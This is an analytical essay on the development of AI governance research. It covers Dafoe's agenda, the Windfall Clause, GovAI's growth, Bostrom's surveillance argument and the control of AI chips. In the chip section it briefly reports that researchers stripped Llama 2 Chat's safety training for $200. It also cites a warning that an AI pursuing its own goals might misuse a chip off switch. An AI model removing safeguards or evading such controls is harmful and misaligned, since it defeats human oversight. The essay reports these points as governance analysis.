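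Ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe asked who should be entitled to make which decisions and by what voting rules. He listed familiar protections against tyranny and oppressive majorities, including free elections, independent courts and federalism. He also recommended recruiting political scientists instead of reinventing good government. Critics found this kind of engagement with existing scholarship missing, but Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of the agenda and of the field.

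### What the agenda ranks highest

Dafoe called international security potentially the most important part of AI politics. He described questions about domestic and mass politics as "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as those in which artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrives within ten years. This makes sense for slow processes such as changes in workers' share of national income. Those changes take decades, so research on them might come too late to help in a crisis a few years away.

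The same reasoning works badly for repression. A ruler with autonomous weapons could use them within weeks, and fast progress would give courts and parliaments less time to prepare. Dafoe put slow changes in inequality and sudden changes in coercive power under one heading, so his ranking lowers the priority of "robust totalitarianism", the first danger on his list. Later research on AI-enabled coups focused on that danger.

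Even his reasons for studying domestic government were largely strategic. He wrote that it matters for extreme stakes because it affects the long-term future of democracy, the character of the American and Chinese governments, and which global institutions are feasible. In a two-sentence subsection on how inequality affects government, he wrote that someone should review the large existing literature. He discussed inequality at more length elsewhere, explaining that digital products cost little to copy, so a few "superstar" firms can take most of a market, and that if AI replaces workers, more income goes to owners of capital, who are fewer and richer than workers.

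Dafoe came closest to answering the objection about causes in his pages on oligopoly. A successful AI service attracts customers, whose data improve the service, which attracts more customers. Countries without such firms fear missing the most profitable part of the world economy and may subsidise national champions. Here Dafoe named commercial and state interests that drive AI. But he thought that once AI brought a strategic military advantage, security concerns would probably dominate economic ones, or at least heavily shape them. Research on the economy would then matter less, although arms makers and technology companies can profit from military demand and so have reason to encourage it.

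In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from about 2019, Dafoe listed a project in which he and three colleagues asked what levers the American government has over AI companies and what levers the companies have over the government. Critics concerned with causes or interests would want to know the same thing.

Dafoe was closer to the field's older view on whether anyone could stop AI. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, he said that stopping progress was politically infeasible and not a workable strategy, even for someone who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. He said he could say much more about this but gave no argument there. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, though, he recalled writing a master's thesis on technological determinism. One of its cases was Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the world out until an American naval force made them open up.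 Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits a society's freedom to choose its own path.

This position is more careful than strict determinism. But Japan was one country holding back while others armed and industrialised. If the leading powers stopped together, each would face much less pressure, so the case is weak evidence against a joint halt.

The agenda also has a section on securitisation, by which Dafoe meant treating AI research as a matter of national security. He wanted to know how likely this was, what legal tools a state could use, and how companies and scientists would react. He had already warned that the mere belief in AI's military value could start a race. But in this section he wrote that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it might be better for leading developers to keep their capabilities from spreading. He therefore treated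 securitisation as a process to study and, in part, as something that might be useful.

Dafoe saw some of the dangers that Cremer and Kemp later described. He and the historian Waqar Zaidi drew lessons from early attempts to control nuclear weapons, including that people make "ugly decisions" in the name of necessity, and that secrecy and fear bring power at home. But in the agenda, Dafoe suggests that stabilising technology may require extensive surveillance of AI projects or a concentration of authority. He asked what the "least infringing" arrangement would be, which is a good question, but he did not answer it.

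Dafoe treated the public mostly as a force to anticipate. His example was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The American government tried to play it down, but public alarm helped change the country's technology policy within months. He thought research on public opinion could help officials communicate after a similar shock and avoid an overreaction. In his slides, he listed "fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the political challenges. He also reported that, in a survey he ran with Baobao Zhang, concern about AI was more typical of women, poorer and less educated people, and people without experience in computer science. These groups were poorly represented in the early field, so treating their fear as a problem to manage is a clear example of the objection about who decides.

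In his 2017 talk, Dafoe recommended some democratic safeguards for any organisation developing advanced AI: a written constitution devoted to the common good, enough openness for outsiders to check that the organisation follows it, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders. He also said that people with power could reject even an ideal proposal, so anyone drafting one had to work with them. This is hard to dispute as a description of politics, but working with the powerful in this way gives them an early veto that ordinary citizens don't have.

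Dafoe explained that the agenda focuses on extreme risks because he wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. He added that this did not imply that extreme risks were the most important ones. The people he thanked included Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky (who then ran Open Philanthropy) and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic). Their comments show how close the new political researchers were to the people they might need to criticise, though they don't discredit the agenda.

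### The Windfall Clause

Dafoe's group turned one of the agenda's economic questions into a proposal, the Windfall Clause, which it set out in a full report in 2020. Dafoe had suggested that it might be easier to agree on sharing future wealth while nobody knew who would have it. People also care less about money in the distant future, and an extra billion means less to someone who already has many billions. The clause applies this reasoning to AI companies.

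Dafoe's slides contain an early version of a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, Carrick Flynn and others. A company would promise in advance that if its profits ever passed a very high threshold, for example a trillion dollars a year, it would distribute the excess to all of humanity. The promise should cost a large technology firm very little. If a company has a one in a thousand chance of earning $1.5 trillion a year in twenty years' time, and would owe $500 billion if it did, the expected cost is $500 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is about $74 million today. If many companies signed, people everywhere would have a claim on the profits of whichever one passed the threshold.

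The proposal is a serious attempt to address distribution across the whole world, not only in the country where the winning company is based. But the promise is cheap mainly because companies think they will probably never have to pay. As the windfall becomes more likely, companies have more reason to refuse to sign or, if they have already signed, to look for a way out. Someone would also have to enforce the contract against a firm richer than most states.

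The threshold also applies to each company separately, so five companies earning $900 billion each would owe nothing, although their combined profits would be $4.5 trillion. The clause would share out wealth without giving the recipients any say in how the company used its technology, so it answers the objection about a single humanity better than the one about who decides.

### How research was supposed to have influence

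In 2020 Dafoe published an essay on how AI governance work could reduce risk, which began by describing three ways of thinking about advanced AI. Many longtermists imagine one or a few superintelligent agents. Others expect an "ecology" of many AI systems, some more like services or companies than agents. Most economists and policy analysts see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes work, war and government even if no machine ever takes control.

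Which people and institutions seem important depends on how one expects AI to develop. Someone who expects one sudden superintelligence will concentrate on the laboratory most likely to build it, while someone who expects a technology like electricity has to study labour markets, nuclear deterrence, surveillance and democratic debate. Dafoe wanted researchers to work on all of these because nobody knew which picture was right. This made the field much broader than it had been in Bostrom's early papers.

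Dafoe also argued that talk of accidents and misuse leaves out "structural risks", harms that arise although no single person could easily have prevented them. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, mechanised warfare and climate change, and he thought it hard to blame any individual or group. The idea moves attention from isolated hazards to the conditions that produce them, which is what Cremer and Kemp later asked for. But his example also shows how it can hide responsibility, because identifiable oil companies lobbied against limits on emissions for decades. Structural analysis answers the objection about causes only if it identifies who benefits from the structure.

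The essay then explains how research might influence decisions. Sooner or later, someone such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state will make an important choice about AI, and research produces things that could help them choose well, including technical solutions, trained advisers, personal connections and intellectual authority. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from something other than its published answers, mostly from building a group of competent people whom decision-makers would trust.

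Dafoe's main example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to bring the weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, much depended on technical details, espionage and the personalities of a few officials. No plan written decades earlier could have covered all that. He expected detailed plans for controlling AI to fail in the same way, so he wanted adaptable experts with trusted access to those with power "in the room".

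Building a network of expert advisers is a sensible way to prepare for an unpredictable crisis, and governments rely on expert advice in other fields. But it also strengthens the objection about who decides. If the main product of research is a network of influential people, outsiders can't judge it by reading the papers. The public needs to know who selects these people, who pays them and whether people with different views can also advise governments.

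### From five researchers to an international field

The organisations' growth reflected the essay's emphasis on people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records a core team of five full-time researchers, who had taken the name Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within FHI. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole. GovAI itself had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a share of a $250,000 grant for work with Zhang.

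The group's early publications included a study of China's AI strategy, a report on malicious uses of AI and a survey of experts on when machines would outperform people. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in a paper that year that the usual focus on hazards was too narrow and that researchers should also study vulnerability and exposure. They called the neglected cases "boring apocalypses", and GovAI counted the paper among its own research. Cremer and Kemp made a similar argument three years later, so one of the best-known criticisms of existential-risk research had already appeared within governance research.

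Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington in 2019, with the $55 million from Open Philanthropy that Cremer and Kemp mention. GovAI separated from Oxford around 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it then operated under Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruist projects, and became fully independent in 2024.

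Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed growing administrative obstacles in the university's Faculty of Philosophy. By then the main governance group had its own staff and funding, so the work continued. Governance research also continued at Oxford, where Toby Ord, for example, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 30 at the end, counting visiting researchers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 40 for the end of 2025, with six more due to start the following month. Spending rose from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. In 2025 the group also moved its British office from Oxford to London, started a fellowship programme in Washington and expanded its research team from 11 to 17. It planned to expand that team by another 25 to 50 per cent in 2026.

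Applications grew much faster than the number of jobs. GovAI received 670 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, when it hosted 81 fellows, or roughly one for every 220 applications. About 60 per cent of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, so this selective programme has considerable influence over who enters the field.

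Newer organisations have also grown. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research and runs its own fellowships, went from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expected to grow by another 50% in 2026. Its fellowship applications rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year. These newer organisations are much larger than the early institutes, though still tiny compared with the companies they study.

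The money still comes from a familiar group of donors. For 2025, GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and donors on two public giving platforms. A year earlier, GovAI had written that it wanted to depend less on a relatively small number of donors. It also advised AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its fellows went on to work for such companies. Governance researchers have therefore not answered the objection about interests by finding independent funding, though we cannot judge whether a particular study is sound from who paid for it.

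The subjects have changed as well. In 2025, GovAI named risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, American policy, economics, regulation and AI agents as its main areas. A threat model describes how someone might cause harm and how likely that harm is. One study estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

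In another study, Amelia Michael examined why American companies want to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. She compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there with one in the United States and found little difference. She suggested that subsidies, other business opportunities or fear of delays in America might explain the companies' interest. Her study addresses the commercial motives behind AI, a subject the field neglects according to the objection about causes.

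None of the six main areas is about domestic repression, the first danger in the 2018 agenda. GovAI planned to expand into governments' own use of AI, including military use, in 2026. Its director also listed fast development and wide adoption of valuable AI among the aims decision-makers have to pursue, alongside protection from harm. Governments are more likely to welcome advice on growth and competitiveness than research on how they might abuse AI, so an organisation that wants to be useful to them has a reason to favour the first kind of work, even if nobody asks it to.

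### Was it a reply to the critics?

The dates give little support to the idea that the field turned to governance in response to criticism. If it had, the criticism should have come first and the founders should have mentioned it.

| Year | Criticism of the field | Events in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Srinivasan on systemic change | |
| 2016 | | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol; Dafoe contacts Bostrom |
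| 2017 | | First draft of the agenda |
| 2018 | Liu, Lauta and Maas on the focus on hazards | Version 1.0 of the agenda; large award to FHI |
| 2019 | | CSET opens |
| 2020 | | Windfall Clause report; Dafoe's essay on influence |
| 2021 | Cremer and Kemp on democracy and emergency powers | GovAI leaves Oxford at about this time |
| 2022–23 | Davidson; Crary; Hobson and Corry | |
| 2024 | | FHI closes; GovAI becomes fully independent |

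Only Srinivasan's review and similar complaints about effective altruism came early enough to have prompted the agenda. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe gave a different motive and mentioned no critics. He started with war deaths, argued that the rarest and largest wars account for most of the expected harm, and then turned to extinction, using the same figure of 10¹⁶ future lives as Bostrom.

He then argued that researchers therefore need to understand politics, because it determines whether technical safety work can succeed. Perhaps aligning a powerful AI system is not very hard if its developers have enough time to test it, as drug companies test medicines, but almost impossible if they don't. Whether they have time depends on competition between companies and between countries.

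Progress in AI explains the timing. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate but planned to work on it only after getting tenure. For years he had reassured friends there was still time, because machines couldn't beat the best human players at Go. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program did so in 2016, he decided not to wait and contacted Bostrom. He also said that interest in governance had the same causes as interest in AI safety and followed about two years later, because AI researchers noticed the problem before social scientists did. GovAI likewise traces its founding to the belief that AI progress would transform the world.

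These are the founders' own accounts, and people don't always know or admit what influenced them. But Dafoe gave this explanation in 2018, before the most detailed criticisms appeared, so he didn't invent it to answer them.

Donors had their own strategy. In 2016 Karnofsky published an essay presenting the risks of advanced AI as an opportunity for philanthropy, and Dafoe took part of his account of "transformative AI" from it. FHI received the large award in 2018, when the group already existed and had a draft agenda. Open Philanthropy's money therefore helps explain why the field grew so quickly, but not why Dafoe started. It may still have affected his choice of topics, since he wrote partly for philanthropists.

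Demand from governments also came mostly later. In 2017 Dafoe told his audience that many people in government were likely to dismiss worries about superintelligence, and that official reports treated it as too distant to need attention, although the agenda's summary claims that leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice. By 2024 GovAI reported that demand for its work had never been greater, and its researchers contributed to European rules, an international safety report and companies' safety policies. This demand helps explain the rapid growth after 2023.

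The evidence therefore suggests that progress in AI and an existing concern about extinction started the shift, and that money and official demand enlarged it. Early critics may have had some unrecorded influence. Research can answer an objection without being intended to, so motive alone doesn't settle whether the later work succeeds, but it does help explain the agenda's priorities. Dafoe came to politics by asking what could go wrong with advanced AI on the largest scale, and he gave most weight to the political questions that seemed relevant to that.

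## Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

While Dafoe's group was growing at FHI, the institute's director, Bostrom, also wrote about state power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what capabilities governments would need if a future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. The article appeared in *Global Policy*, a journal aimed partly at policymakers. Bostrom thanked Dafoe and several other governance researchers for their help, and his funding came from the European Research Council rather than a technology fortune.

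### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, not careful policy.

In Bostrom's main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A government could close every physics department, but the students it expelled would work out why. Even if it confiscated glass, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot, some people would still destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls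 this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order break down completely.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely, with many people acting largely from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

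Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold, which is far short of extinction, because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. People who reject longtermism therefore still have to answer his case for extraordinary powers.

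### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes", the battery-and-glass bomb | Policing that stops attackers in advance, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance that can bind states |
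| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| 0 | People proceed in good faith and are disastrously wrong | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution, though it may not be enough |

The last type has a partial precedent. Scientists predicted that the American "Castle Bravo" nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Earlier calculations about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere happened to be right.

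Bostrom doesn't propose surveillance for all four. He doubts that closer monitoring of citizens would help against a first strike, and thinks it could make war worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### From vulnerability to surveillance

The definition of the hypothesis suggests four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police people preventively, or govern the world effectively. Bostrom argues that the first two offer only limited protection. Ending almost all invention would be unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that they require total surveillance, or stop developing technology and suffer what is by definition a catastrophe. Someone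 who doesn't regard a technologically static society as a catastrophe has more options, although a worldwide halt would still be very hard to enforce.

Changing the motives of half the would-be attackers would reduce the risk of disaster by much less than half. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers reduces it by only about 0.3 of a step, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If the uncertainty spans three to six steps, this prevents disaster in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which is about the reduction he suggests.

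That leaves policing and governance. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and punishment won't deter them. A state would have to notice their preparations and intervene. Bostrom describes an extreme form of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Algorithms interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. If a tag cost about $140 per person a year, he estimates, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. He says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways someone could use the system.

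Policing within states isn't enough if one country refuses to do it. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions after a single release, a state without adequate controls would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. He leaves open who would compel it. For his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would work as well as a treaty organisation, though citizens of every other country would have good reason to care which it was.

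Bostrom doubts that waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system would work. A reliable system would take many years to build, while the warning might last only days or hours, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate and showing each official only the information needed for a decision.

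### What Bostrom recommended

A box above the main text lists four "policy implications". The first is that technology policy shouldn't assume that all progress is beneficial or that society can manage any harm afterwards. The second is that civilisation would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be generally able to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within everyone's reach, and in some scenarios would need it before the invention. The third lists narrower measures against biological risks, such as background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. The fourth is that countries should use times of relative peace to build better ways of settling disputes.

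The sentence on surveillance is conditional, since it describes what a general capacity would require and isn't a recommendation to build one. But the box omits the article's main reservations. A minister who read only the box would learn what worldwide surveillance could prevent but not how a government might abuse it.

In the main text, Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He warns that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. In the notes, he adds that even a well-run surveillance system might inspire copies that lack democratic safeguards. He does not judge the overall balance and concludes only that there is a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global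 governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

Bostrom's practical suggestions are much more modest. He writes that anyone trying to protect civilisation might sensibly begin where black balls seem most likely, by tracking dangerous biological materials, improving protection for whistleblowers and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. He also tells scientists not to work on bioweapons or on laser methods of enriching uranium.

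### Does the text support the critics?

Hobson and Corry say the hypothesis is the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead, and that Bostrom advocates urgent exceptional measures. Cremer and Kemp describe extreme policing and surveillance as his "preferred solution" and argue that aspiring autocrats could use such ideas to subvert democratic institutions.

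Calling the system Bostrom's "preferred solution" is inaccurate, because he declines to say whether anyone should build it. Cremer and Kemp also write that he dismisses stopping "certain" technologies as hardly realistic. In the 2019 article, he says that about ending nearly all invention, and he then recommends abandoning some dangerous research. "Uncritical" isn't quite fair either, because he warns about despotism.

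Bostrom's defenders sometimes claim too much. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that people frequently misread Bostrom, and that he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if someone invented a biological weapon able to kill billions. This describes one passage fairly. But Bostrom also writes that the protection surveillance and global governance offer is "a considerable reason" to bring them about, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. So there is already some reason to expand these powers, before anyone finds a black ball. His argument about timing strengthens that reason, so Hobson and Corry are partly right about urgency.

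The general defence, that analysing an option isn't the same as endorsing it, is sound. Opponents of surveillance also need to know when it would work and what could replace it. But the defence is weaker for advice to governments than for a philosopher's exploration, and Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom presented the idea in a policy journal, a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, a popular podcast and the magazine *Aeon*. Bostrom ends the 2019 article by telling people who can influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes "may be the only way to achieve a general ability" to stabilise civilisation. In the 2021 *Aeon* version that Cremer and Kemp quote, such changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Without "a general ability", the sentence seems to rule out the narrower measures that Bostrom had recommended.

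Bostrom explains that he will say almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government because people already know them well. Scholars can reasonably divide work this way, but an official may read only his article and see almost no discussion of those disadvantages. Cremer and Kemp's warning about autocrats remains a prediction, since they name no government that has used his argument.

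They also cite research that found little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The Panopticon would be far more intrusive than any American programme, so this research doesn't show that it would fail. But it would have to be almost perfectly reliable, and Bostrom gives no evidence that software could tell an attacker's preparations from ordinary laboratory work.

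### Later replies

Several replies dispute Bostrom's premises. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, grants that Bostrom doesn't claim our world is vulnerable. But it challenges the common belief that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. It also warns that rare, extreme cases are a poor basis for general rules. The lack of a past trend is a good reason to doubt that a black ball is near, though a single invention could still break the pattern.

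*on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another forum post, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first objection has limited force against a weapon that needs only one user. The second is closer to the objection about causes. In Bostrom's metaphor, the balls are in the urn before anyone reaches in, but in reality governments and companies decide which research to pay for. Bostrom partly concedes this when he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors hoping for "gold and glory, and citations", but he then concentrates on controlling the people who use dangerous inventions and says much less about those who fund them.

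The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a related but friendly criticism. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections so that researchers can locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that a mechanic doesn't replace a whole car because one part has failed. Such a map might make targeted bans more practical, but it would also help an attacker, and Bostrom had warned that risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

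Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule enlarges the apocalyptic residual by radicalising people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance meant to catch such people might therefore create more of them. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling or halving the number of attackers would change the risk only modestly. Ćirković's objection is more serious if repression multiplies that number many times over or radicalises officials who run the system.

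By 2025, AI researchers were treating surveillance as both a protection and a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and global government among the developments that could fix one set of values in place for an extremely long time, but notes that surveillance could also expose bioterrorists or people plotting a coup. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Bostrom in a question about the minimal intervention in other countries needed to keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example. It adds that, after a successful American national project, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems. That would let the United States, or its AI systems, decide how closely to watch everyone else, though the paper's list of questions also includes how to avoid authoritarianism.

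### Omission and emergency powers

The article is strong evidence against the charge that existential-risk work ignores politics. One of the field's founders wrote at length about police power, sovereignty, deterrence and the failure of nuclear disarmament, and drew on historians and scholars of international relations. But his engagement with politics was uneven. He described Cold War nuclear strategy in detail and examined no actual surveillance state, though the history of such states is the obvious place to learn how officials use the powers he had in mind.

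The article gives critics of emergency powers better evidence than Bostrom's 2002 passage on pre-emptive force, because the measures would apply to everyone and might never end. Emergency laws can expire when a war or an epidemic is over. But Bostrom writes that a vulnerable world stays vulnerable permanently if no protective technology is possible, so the reason for the powers would be permanent too. He limits their purpose to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. However, a camera that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone organising a strike, and whoever controlled the system would decide whether to respect the limit.

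His narrower proposals are easier to defend. A rule requiring checks on the customers of a few DNA suppliers leaves most people alone, and a legislature can review or repeal it. Later plans to monitor AI chips likewise involve watching a small number of suppliers and large buyers instead of whole populations.

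## Governing AI through control of computing chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Compute governance means using those chips to influence who builds AI, how fast and under what rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest account of the idea. Its 19 authors included researchers from GovAI, the Institute for Law & AI and CSER, and five who listed OpenAI as an affiliation. They disagreed about which measures would be desirable and presented most of them as options to study.

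Parts of the idea were older. Dafoe's 2018 agenda already included measuring AI inputs and verifying and enforcing agreements. The United States was also already using its power over chips when the paper appeared, having restricted sales to China more than a year earlier, in October 2022. Sastry and colleagues discuss those controls without endorsing them.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

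AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job can't run another. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy a published one. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed, which they can't do with talent. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over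 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A regulator could inspect every large AI cluster without looking at anyone's phone or laptop, which makes the approach far less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags.

The paper compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both put a scarce physical input through a long, expensive process that inspectors can follow. Chips are in one way easier to restrict, since some steps in their production depend on a single company, while at least six manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. But detectors at a port can find uranium by its radiation, and chips give off no such signal.

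A trained model is also a file. If someone publishes or steals its weights, the numbers set during training, other people can run it with far less compute than the training took. They can also modify it cheaply. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, with $200 and one chip. Control over compute is therefore much weaker once a model has been trained.

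### Visibility and the arithmetic of thresholds

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute for governance: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building powerful AI. For example, an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 told companies to notify the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that level when the paper came out.

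A rule of thumb estimates how much compute a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

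6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. The same model would reach the European threshold if trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one if trained on about 42 trillion. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in use.

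Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, that training uses 30 per cent of this capacity, and that renting one chip costs $5.60 an hour. On those figures, 20,000 chips could train the example model in about 70 days for roughly $190 million. They say that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, but their assumptions imply more than $500 million. Either figure supports the claim that the American threshold did not affect universities and small companies.

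The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, partly because such models might help someone design a weapon. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

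The American reporting rule ended for a political reason, before it could become technically outdated, when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Unless a legislature has put the duty to report into law, a new president can quickly end it, and the government can then no longer know what companies are training.

### Allocation and enforcement

Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government can give it to universities, reserve some for poorer countries or deny it to rivals. The most ambitious proposal in the paper is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most of the leading chips and decide how quickly to release them. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, for example, the reserve might fill half of every order and hold the rest back for at least six months.

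Sastry and colleagues warn that a reserve would raise prices, cost governments a great deal and give excessive power to whoever ran it. They call control over the pace of a whole technical field a power "that society rarely entrusts to policymakers". Even so, they treat that pace as something people can choose. Dafoe had told effective altruists in 2017 that stopping progress was politically infeasible, so this is a change from the field's earlier assumptions. In practice, governments have denied compute to others mainly through export controls.

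A chip can help enforce the rules by showing where it is. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and receives the correct answer 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, Nvidia has built and offers customers optional software that can indicate which country its chips are in. The company has opposed legislation that would make such checks compulsory. Congress was considering one such bill, the Chip Security Act, in November 2026.

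A location check can catch smuggling, but it can't show who is using a chip or for what. Sastry and colleagues discuss more intrusive methods. A chip could hold a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop working if the licence expires. Or it could block a very large training run until several parties had signed their approval, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The paper calls these mechanisms highly speculative. It warns that hackers, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might misuse a remote off switch. Joint approval could stop one reckless company, but would also give each party with a veto great power over everyone else's research.

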